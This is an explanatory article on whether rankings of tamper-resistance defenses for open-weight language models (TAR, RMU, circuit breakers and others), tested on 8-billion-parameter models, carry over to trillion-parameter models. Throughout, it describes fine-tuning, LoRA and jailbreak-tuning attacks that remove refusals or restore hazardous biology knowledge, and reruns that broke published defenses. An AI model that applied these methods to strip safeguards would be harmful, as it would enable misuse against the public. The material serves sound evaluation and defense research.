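# Do tamper-resistance rankings from small open models hold for larger models and other model families?

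## Tamper-resistance rankings and the small models behind them

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. These are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series run on the company's servers, where staff can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes weights permanently gives up those controls. The strongest open models now trail the closed ones by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open model, when its weights came out in November 2026, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security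 fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

Any safeguard that keeps an open-weight model from helping with harm therefore has to be built into the weights. The usual one is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples until it declines harmful requests, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can also try to produce a model that lacks this knowledge, so that it could give little harmful help even if it complied with every request.

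Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations it computes while processing text, in a way that weakens a safeguard. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them too, so some tampering is accidental. *Tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard withstands tampering. It is only meaningful relative to an attack budget, which is the number of examples, training steps or attempts the attacker gets.

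### The defenses

A defense is a training method meant to make a safeguard survive tampering. Developers can intervene as early as the pretraining data by removing text on a dangerous subject before the model first trains, as Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did in their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*. This is called pretraining filtering. Pretraining is the most expensive step in building a model, and a fair test of filtering requires doing it twice, once with the filter and once without. A post-training defense modifies an existing model, so a university group can download a model and add one. Other methods supervise or repair a model during later fine-tuning, but they need a provider who controls that fine-tuning, and nobody does once the weights are public. Public comparisons consist almost entirely of post-training defenses, and five of these defenses appear repeatedly.

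*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, and an outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard still holds after the simulated attack. A separate loss term protects ordinary abilities. The researchers applied TAR both to refusal and to knowledge useful for building weapons, and reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

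Booster, by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, simulates a single attack step during safety training. The model's loss on harmful examples at weights *w* is *h(w)*, and a lower loss means the model has learned those examples better. One attack step of size *α* changes the loss to *h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)*. Booster multiplies the resulting drop, *h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)*, by a coefficient *λ* and adds it to the ordinary safety-training loss, so training favors weights from which a harmful step lowers *h* only slightly.

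SEAM is designed so that training a model toward harmful answers also degrades its general competence. To do this, its loss function pushes the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks in opposing directions.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) removes knowledge from a model, or at least access to it. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024 with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Training pushes the model's activations at a chosen layer toward a fixed random direction when it processes text on the dangerous subject, which scrambles its representation of the topic. Training also keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

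Circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting, work on activations as well. Andy Zou and colleagues trained models to shift the activations that accompany a harmful answer away from their original positions, so that the answer breaks down as the model begins to write it. They designed the method mainly to resist hostile prompts, which is relevant context for its poor results against fine-tuning.

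### How TamperBench makes a ranking

For years, researchers tested their own defenses with their own attacks and metrics. Stephen Casper and colleagues observed that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams who attack the defenses put the state of the art at several hundred. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites that gap as a reason for building a common test, and its protocol is the clearest example of how a ranking is produced.

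The paper starts with 21 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Sixteen have no added defense: Llama 3 models at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and Mistral at 7 billion, each in a base version and a post-trained one. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense: TAR, circuit breakers, or one of three methods (CRL, LAT and ReFAT) that also train on the model's internal representations. A separate experiment in the paper applies seven defenses to three models, which gives a different set of 21.

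Every model then undergoes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to represent users who weaken a safeguard by accident. One of these updates all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, a technique that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Six attacks fine-tune on harmful data. One updates all the weights, one uses LoRA, one uses translated data, and three are types of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with the sort of framing found in jailbreak prompts. The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the numerical form of the input while the model runs. The fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples and at most 1,024 steps.

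An attack's success depends heavily on its settings, so a defense can look strong merely because the attacker chose bad ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a hyperparameter sweep to search for the training settings that make each attack strongest. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tries 40 configurations, using earlier results to choose later ones. They run the attack on the model's input only once per model, with settings from earlier work, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

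After each trial they measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that scores every answer from 0 to 1. In the main results the grader is another language model working from a rubric. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets two marks from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is their average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attack refused 10% of the time, with mean marks of 4.82 and 4.75. Calculating from these averages is only approximate, but 0.90 × (4.785 − 1)/4 gives 0.85, the harmfulness score they report. The absolute scores depend on the grader, and a second one, a small model fine-tuned for the job, gives the same attacked model 0.76.

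An attacker gains little from a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason, and an unrestricted search finds such models. One full fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore set a utility limit by discarding every trial that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to about 40.5%. Among the remaining trials, they keep the one with the highest harmfulness. The search optimizes only for harmfulness and they apply the limit afterwards, so for a model that loses accuracy easily, the final score may depend on only a few of the 40 trials.

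Each model has nine scores, one per attack, and two summary numbers. The worst-case score is the highest of the nine and measures what a determined attacker can get. The average over the malicious attacks better indicates how much searching that attacker would have to do, since a model vulnerable to one attack can have the same worst-case score as a model vulnerable to all of them. The two numbers can therefore rank the models differently.

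The spread is small, and all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and averages from 0.82 to 0.85, so differences of a few hundredths of a point determine the order within that group. The defended models mostly did no better, and none kept both its safeguard and its usefulness under the full set of attacks.

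### TamperTest, a second framework

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a public framework that instead tests whether fine-tuning brings out hazardous biological knowledge, using the biology part of WMDP. It measures this throughout the attack as well as at the end. A model that resists for 400 steps before failing is more tamper-resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

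Their attacks run for 500 steps, with a check every 100. At each check they multiply safety, defined as the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its mean accuracy on three general tests:

TRS(*t*) = Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*)

The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under that curve over the whole attack. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. Multiplying at each moment prevents a model from scoring high by being safe at one time and capable at another.

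The eleven models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Phi and Gemma families. Three are defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with TRI scores of 0.321 for LAT, 0.297 for circuit breakers and 0.145 for TAR, the lowest of all eleven models. Yet in TamperBench, a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the only defended model with clearly lower worst-case harmfulness than its undefended original. Both teams found that TAR had badly damaged the model's general ability. TamperTest counts that damage throughout, whereas TamperBench's utility limit compares a tampered model with its own starting point, however low. So TAR's rank depends on the scoring rule even when model size stays the same.

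Small differences between models in TamperTest call for some caution. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per benchmark, which gives an accuracy near one half a standard error of about 0.05. The best defended model beat the undefended comparison model by 0.005. That comparison model was also Llama 3.1 8B, a later release than the Llama 3 8B that the defenses modify. The TAR model's average "safety", which is its error rate, was 0.917. Random guessing on four-option questions would give 0.75, which suggests that the TAR model had often stopped giving valid answers.

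### Why the tests stop at 8 billion parameters

The simplest reason for testing on small models is that most released checkpoints of defended models are the same small size. Researchers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, to test a defense without redoing its training. All five defended checkpoints in TamperBench and all three in TamperTest are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tamirisa and colleagues offer a TAR model of that type for download, and in October 2024 they replaced it with a second version after finding contaminated training data in the first. When Hossain and colleagues trained defended models themselves, they used the settings that the original papers gave for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers with a new defense also want to compare it with earlier ones, which were released at 8 billion parameters, so they keep using that size.

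*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examines tampering that needs no training, also covers three small models: a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a "self-destructive" defense, and Qwen3.5-9B.

Memory is the second constraint. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes and fits on one data-center GPU. Updating all the weights takes far more memory, because the training program also stores a gradient and several running quantities for every parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters and about 1.1 terabytes for 70 billion. A single machine with several GPUs can handle the smaller of these. LoRA avoids most of the extra storage, but the computer still has to load the model. Defenses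 such as TAR are more demanding than the attacks they guard against, because every update of the defended model includes a simulated attack.

Testing tamper resistance also takes many runs. TamperBench ran 40 trials for each of eight attacks and a single run of the input attack, which made 321 runs per model and 6,741 for all 21 models. Each fine-tuning trial requires training a model and then grading it on two benchmarks. A researcher who also wants to sweep the defense's own settings has to repeat much of this for each candidate setting. For two larger undefended models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues ran only 30 trials on one or two attacks. They found these models about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives.

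### The open models of late 2026

According to Raschka, the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for its model, 350 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model used in most public comparisons of defenses.

The design differs as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing mechanism that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 104 billion of its parameters process each token, as 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model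 'Ergo'* (2026). TrustList's *Ergo launch* page lists 55 billion active parameters and 256 routed experts, of which 8 work on each token alongside one that is always on. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is in the same class, with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, as Franzen (2026) wrote at its launch in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of its weights on October 29.

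| Model | Weights public | Total parameters | Active per token | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | April 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion (dense) | 16 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | about 2 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | about 5.6 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 2.22 TB |

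Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, so a fine-tuning step on Kimi K3.1 Pro needs roughly 13 times the arithmetic of the same step on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is expensive, but a company could afford it. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because any token may need any expert. At 16-bit precision, Kimi's weights alone would fill 70 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each, and full fine-tuning would take about 45 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces them to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still more than most academic groups can handle.

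All the models in TamperBench and TamperTest, defended and undefended, are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. But small models are no longer always dense. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, describes MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.77 billion are active. A group with modest hardware could therefore test a defense on the newer architecture without needing a model with close to a trillion parameters.

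The developers of the largest models have the hardware to test their tamper resistance directly. However, most technical reports for frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluation, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review by Casper and colleagues.

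## What it means for a ranking to transfer

Without tampering tests on the largest models, anyone who wants to know how a defense would fare on one has to extrapolate from results at 7 or 8 billion parameters. The extrapolation can rest on any of four claims, which people often run together:

1. The order holds. If defense A is harder to defeat than defense B on the small model, it is also harder to defeat on the large one. This is ranking transfer in the strict sense.
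2. The ratios hold. If A takes twice as much effort to defeat as B on the small model, it takes twice as much on the large one.
3. The attack budget is still adequate. A budget that was enough to defeat a weak defense on the small model is enough to defeat it on the large one.
4. The verdict holds. A defense that passes or fails a fixed standard on the small model does the same on the large one.

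The natural measure of effort is the recovery budget, the smallest attack budget that restores a suppressed capability or behavior to a set level. If the ratios between recovery budgets hold, so does the order. But if every recovery budget is ten times higher on the larger model, the ratios and the order stay the same, while an attack budget that defeated every defense at 8 billion parameters may now defeat none. The tester could then mistake a weak attack for a strong defense. A pass-or-fail verdict can also hold when the order changes. All the models that Hossain and colleagues tested had worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, so a standard that allowed at most 0.5 would fail every one of them, whatever their order.

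Different decisions depend on different claims. A developer choosing between two defenses needs the order, and also the ratios if the better defense does more damage to the model's general ability. A tester planning an evaluation of a large model needs to know whether the old budget is adequate. Someone deciding whether to release weights needs the verdict. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares a well-stated verdict to the TL-15 rating for safes, which covers 15 minutes of work by an expert with ordinary burglary tools. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and applies only within those limits.

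### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of defenses is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they disagree. *K* defenses form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. Pairwise decision accuracy, *A*, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so τ = 2*A* − 1. Five defenses form ten pairs, so if two neighbors in the ranking swap places on the larger model and nothing else changes, *A* is 0.9 and τ is 0.8.

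When a study covers few defenses, even perfect agreement between rankings is weak evidence that the ranking transfers. TamperTest covers three defenses, which have only six possible orders, so a random order would match the original one time in six. With five defenses, the chance falls to one in 120.

Both measures also count every swap equally, although a swap at the top matters far more to someone who will use only one defense. Among 25 candidates, a ranking that puts the worst one first and orders the others correctly still has 276 of 300 pairs in the right order, an accuracy of 92%. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out how much a decision-maker can lose by relying on pairwise accuracy. With *K* candidates and pairwise accuracy *A*, the worst possible loss from picking the top-ranked candidate is (1 − *A*)*K*(*K* − 1)/2, as a share of the scoring scale and capped at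 1. For five defenses and an accuracy of 0.9, the worst possible loss is the entire scale, because the one pair in the wrong order may be the top two, and the gap between them may span the scale. The formula does not estimate how likely such a loss is.

Benchmarks that average over several attacks have a further problem. Viola proved that an evaluator can order the candidates perfectly on every single task and still pick the worst one overall. The same can happen with attacks. Take two defenses with these invented harmfulness scores, where lower is safer:

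| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, defense A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.375 |
| Small model, defense B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Large model, defense A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Large model, defense B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Suppose defense A scores better than defense B under attack 1 and worse under attack 2, on both a small model and a large one. The ranking under each attack then transfers perfectly, but A can still have the better average on the small model and B on the large one, because the gaps between their scores can change with model size. A study of ranking transfer therefore needs to publish the scores for each attack along with any Kendall's tau.

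### When two defenses swap places

A simple model shows how a reversal could come about. Suppose the recovery cost *C* of a defense depends on model size *N* according to

log *C* = *a* + *b* · log *N*

Each defense has its own *a*, which sets the general level of effort an attack takes, and its own *b*, which sets how that effort changes with model size. A model ten times larger takes 26% more effort to attack if *b* is 0.1, and half as much if *b* is −0.3.

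Two defenses swap places at the size *N*\* where their costs are equal. Setting *a*_A + *b*_A · log *N*\* equal to *a*_B + *b*_B · log *N*\* and solving gives

log *N*\* = (*a*_A − *a*_B) / (*b*_B − *b*_A)

In practice a tester knows the two costs at some size *N*₀ and has no direct view of *a*. The ratio of the costs changes with size in proportion to (*N*/*N*₀) raised to the power *b*_A − *b*_B, and it reaches 1 at

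*N*\* = *N*₀ · (*C*_A / *C*_B)^(1/(*b*_B − *b*_A))

where *C*_A and *C*_B are the costs at *N*₀. If the exponents are equal, the lines never cross and the ratio is the same at every size. If the leading defense also has the higher exponent, its lead grows.

For an invented example, suppose that at 8 billion parameters defense A takes 400 fine-tuning steps to defeat and defense B takes 200. Suppose also that the number of steps scales with parameter count as a power law, with an exponent of −0.3 for A and +0.1 for B. A starts with twice as many steps as B, and the exponents differ by 0.4, so the two are equal at 8 × 2^(1/0.4) = 8 × 2^2.5, or about 45 billion parameters. Above that size, B ranks higher.

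| Model size (invented example) | Cost of defeating A | Cost of defeating B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 400 steps | 200 steps |
| 45 billion | 238 steps | 238 steps |
| 70 billion | 209 steps | 248 steps |
| 1 trillion | 94 steps | 324 steps |

The four claims fail at different model sizes. The ratio changes immediately and is down to 1.4 at 20 billion parameters. The order still holds at that size but reverses at 45 billion. A test budget of 250 steps is enough to defeat B at 8 billion parameters and barely enough at 70 billion, but at a trillion it would be too small and B would look unbreakable. Both defenses meet a standard of surviving 150 steps at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, even though their order reverses between those sizes, but A fails it at a trillion.

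The crossing point depends heavily on the exponents. It is 32 billion parameters if they differ by 0.5 and 256 billion if they differ by 0.2. It also depends on the starting gap. If breaking the two defenses had taken 220 and 200 steps at 8 billion parameters, the original exponents would put the crossing at about 10 billion, so the ranking of nearly tied defenses may change even at the next larger model in the same family. Measuring real exponents requires experiments that train the same model at several sizes. Two sizes are not enough to check whether a power law holds, since a straight line on a log-log plot fits any two points.

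The crossing occurs at the same model size whether the attack is measured in training steps or in computation, but the choice of unit greatly changes how the attacker's requirement scales with size. In a dense model, the computation for each training token is proportional to the number of parameters. If the attack uses the same amount of text per step at every size, converting steps into computation adds 1 to both exponents and leaves their difference unchanged. Defense A's exponent rises from −0.3 to 0.7, so an attacker would need less than a quarter of the steps to defeat it at a trillion parameters, but about 29 times the computation. For mixture-of-experts models, *N* is ambiguous because it could mean active or total parameters.

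### Noise at a single size

A ranking also has to be repeatable on the model that produced it. Suppose two defenses have the same true order on a small and a large model, and a tester scores each defense once per model. If the true gap equals one standard error of a single score, each comparison identifies the better defense about 76% of the time, so the two comparisons agree only about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). With a gap of three standard errors, they agree 97% of the time. Before attributing a reversal to model size, a researcher should find out how often repeated tests on the same model reverse the order by chance.

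Chance affects results mainly through the random seed, the number that determines things like the order of the training examples. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defenses, RepNoise and BECON. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material toward random noise, as RMU does. The comparison includes a rerun, with three seeds, of the two attacks under which RepNoise had done better than BECON. Lower harmfulness scores are better.

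| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with 20 passes over the data, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| Attack with 20 passes over the data, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Attack with a different learning rate, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Attack with a different learning rate, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

The paper's main results came from seed 1, the only one of the three that favored RepNoise. Under the second attack, which defense does better depends on how one summarizes the runs. RepNoise has the slightly lower mean, BECON does better on two of the three seeds, and an attacker who kept the best of three tries would get 46 against RepNoise and 34 against BECON. Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged that RepNoise could succeed or fail depending on the seed, and gave this as their reason for leaving averages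 over seeds out of the main paper.

Test settings can also reorder models, because a change in settings can affect some models much more than others. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed TamperBench's utility limit from a 10% loss of accuracy to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The choice of harmfulness test matters too, since increases in their main measure, StrongREJECT, correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks.

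Comparisons across model sizes need to account for how many attack settings were tried on each model, because testers may try fewer on larger models, where each try takes more compute. Suppose one setting in 20 defeats a defense. A random search of 40 settings finds at least one that works 87% of the time, and a search of five does so 23% of the time. If a team tries 40 settings on its small model and five on its large one, the large model will usually look safer even if the defense is equally weak on both.

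### The 2024 re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues showed how much of this had gone wrong in practice by rerunning attacks from the original papers on the official RepNoise checkpoint, based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a TAR checkpoint based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RepNoise was supposed to keep refusing more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR was supposed to withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had presented TAR as the first method to prove robust under its authors' red-teaming.

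For RepNoise, the original code fed the training examples to the attack in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings, turned on random shuffling, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The originally published scores were reported correctly, but they came from a single run and fell at the favorable end of the reruns' wide range.

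The TAR results followed the same pattern. Before any attack, the model answered about 25% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, no better than guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, and every attack brought accuracy above 60% at least once, close to that of the original Llama model.

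The researchers then replaced the original papers' custom training code with a widely used standard library, and the attacks became more consistent and generally more successful. A small change to the learning-rate schedule turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that reliably worked. An earlier version of the TAR model scored near chance when the test questions were in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put them in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers out of the full responses. The later version did not show this jump, though it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

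They also objected to the way the TAR paper summarized its results. Its main table averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same dataset. Two of the 28 used LoRA, and these largely broke the defense, as the TAR paper had reported. Those two made up 7% of the average, so the average gave a poor idea of the worst case.

Qi and colleagues showed that a defense could go from passing to failing even when the model, the defense and the attack settings were unchanged. If one run per model can give the wrong verdict at 7 or 8 billion parameters, then comparing one run at 8 billion with one at 70 billion cannot establish whether size made a difference. They did not rank the two defenses against each other, and could not have done so fairly, because they tested them on different base models with different measures.

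### How often small tests pick the winner elsewhere

Companies that train language models face a similar problem when choosing training data. They cannot afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small ones and assume that the ranking will hold. This practice provides the best available base rate for how often rankings from small models hold for large ones.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They took the true order of the datasets from the 1-billion-parameter models' average performance on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs of datasets correctly, equivalent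 to a tau of 0.6. That is far better than the 50% expected by chance, but about 60 of the 300 pairs were in the wrong order, even though the largest models were less than seven times the size.

The results behind this average varied widely between benchmarks. For one set of easy science questions, small models predicted the order of the datasets with a hundred-thousandth of the computation. For another benchmark, BoolQ, they did little better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models. According to Magnusson and colleagues, much of this variation arises because a benchmark predicts well when scores differ more between datasets than between repeated runs. Changing the measure sometimes helped. On two coding benchmarks, the small models were too weak to produce right answers, so their accuracy could not be used to rank the datasets, but the probability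 they assigned to the right answer predicted about 80% of pairs correctly.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this balance as a ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average. Across benchmarks, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how well a ranking carried over to the 1-billion-parameter models, while neither signal nor noise alone was predictive. The worst-case scores of TamperBench's undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters span only 0.04. If scores from repeated attacks on one of these models had a standard deviation of 0.02, the whole range would be only twice the noise, which is a poor basis for predicting the order at any other size.

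Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from curves fitted to results at several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the datasets at one size. Unlike assuming a fixed order, extrapolation can in principle predict a crossing. The fitted trends crossed often, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The same difficulty will affect estimates of *b* for tampering defenses, which will probably be based on fewer sizes and fewer runs.

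Training settings can also change small-scale rankings of datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that minor changes in the learning rate reversed conclusions about which dataset was better, and that rankings were more sensitive to the learning rate than to the other settings tested. A comparison that uses one learning rate for all candidates may partly measure how well each candidate suits that rate.

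More seeds and better measures reduce this kind of error, but they do not help when the correct ranking itself changes with scale. Two studies found such a change in data-quality filtering, which keeps the text that seems most useful for training and differs from removing text on a dangerous subject. The first, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a web collection, with documents scored by their similarity to benchmark questions. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, the strictest filter was best. Curves fitted to runs of up to about 6 × 10²¹ operations predict that the best share is 10% at around 10²² operations and 30% beyond 10²³. The best percentage follows a power law, 4 × 10⁻⁵ · *C*^0.25, where *C* here is the number of training operations, so a ten-thousandfold increase in computation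 raises the best share tenfold. A team that ranked the four filters with small models would choose the strictest one, and repeating the experiment would make the team more confident in that choice.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that unfiltered web text gave the worst results at low computation and the best at high computation. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on a sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, both raw and after each of five filters. Raw text overtook filtered text earlier in training for larger models, and for the smallest model it showed no sign of ever overtaking four of the five filters. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimated that raw text would beat a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations. Such a reversal matters only if it occurs between the scale of the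 models people test and the scale of the models they release. This one is estimated to occur at some 2,000 times the computation of the largest training run the paper cites, so for now a developer would still be right to filter.

None of these studies involved an adversary, so they provide limited evidence about tampering. Benchmark questions do not change in response to the model, and a dataset's score is an average over ordinary training runs. A tampering score is instead the best result someone finds when trying to break one particular model, so a single new attack can erase a defense's lead. Defenses also have settings that their inventors chose for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a defense may rank lower on a larger model only because nobody retuned it. In DataDecide, careful researchers reached 80% accuracy with nobody working against them, and over a sevenfold range of model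 sizes, compared with the 350-fold range up to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

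## Why size and architecture could change resistance

The ranking of defenses can change on a larger model only if size affects some defenses more than others. Researchers have proposed reasons why resistance might fall or rise with model size. Most of these reasons concern attack budgets, and any effect on the ranking has to be inferred from them.

### Learning from less data

Larger pretrained models tend to need less data to learn a new task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that when fine-tuning data were scarce, the amount of data saved by pretraining grew as a power of the model's parameter count. Tampering also relies on small datasets, so an attacker should need fewer examples and steps on a larger model, though not necessarily less computation.

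Faster learning alone would not change the ranking of defenses that leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, since it speeds up the attack on all of them. It could widen the gap between those defenses and pretraining filtering. Restoring a refused behavior takes little information, whereas an attacker on a filtered model has to supply the missing facts, and no model can learn facts that its training examples do not contain. There is little direct evidence. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained filtered models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones needed only slightly fewer tokens to recover. Faster learning also helps the defender, because each safety training example has more effect.

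A related argument is that fine-tuning a larger model requires adjusting fewer independent quantities. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured this in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as *θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*, where *θ*₀ is the original weights and *P* is a fixed random matrix, and trained only *z*, a short list of numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of *z* that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. On one paraphrase task, 200 numbers were enough for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. After the same number of pretraining updates, larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

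If that holds for tampering, methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, should come closer to full fine-tuning as models grow. This would most weaken defenses that resist full fine-tuning better than they resist LoRA, such as TAR, which LoRA attacks largely broke even at 8 billion parameters. However, the 2020 paper used ordinary language benchmarks, with no safeguard to defeat.

### Reverting toward pretraining

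Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to springs in series. A model learns from a huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller safety dataset, and later fine-tuning pulls on both "springs". In their theory, the model's fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

|*D*ᵢ| · Δ*KL*ᵢ ≈ constant

Here |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i* and Δ*KL*ᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's output distribution and that dataset's. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance therefore damages the safety training about a million times more than the pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity."

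One experiment trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more of the safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining data increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

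Elasticity predicts that larger models and models with more pretraining need less fine-tuning to reach the first large loss of safety. It also suggests that extra safety training adds less durability than it appears to, so a defense that relies mostly on such training could rank lower on larger models. Filtering should keep its rank or rise, because a filtered model that reverts to its pretraining still lacks knowledge of the filtered subject. The ranking might also depend on the chosen recovery level, since safety declines quickly at first and slowly later.

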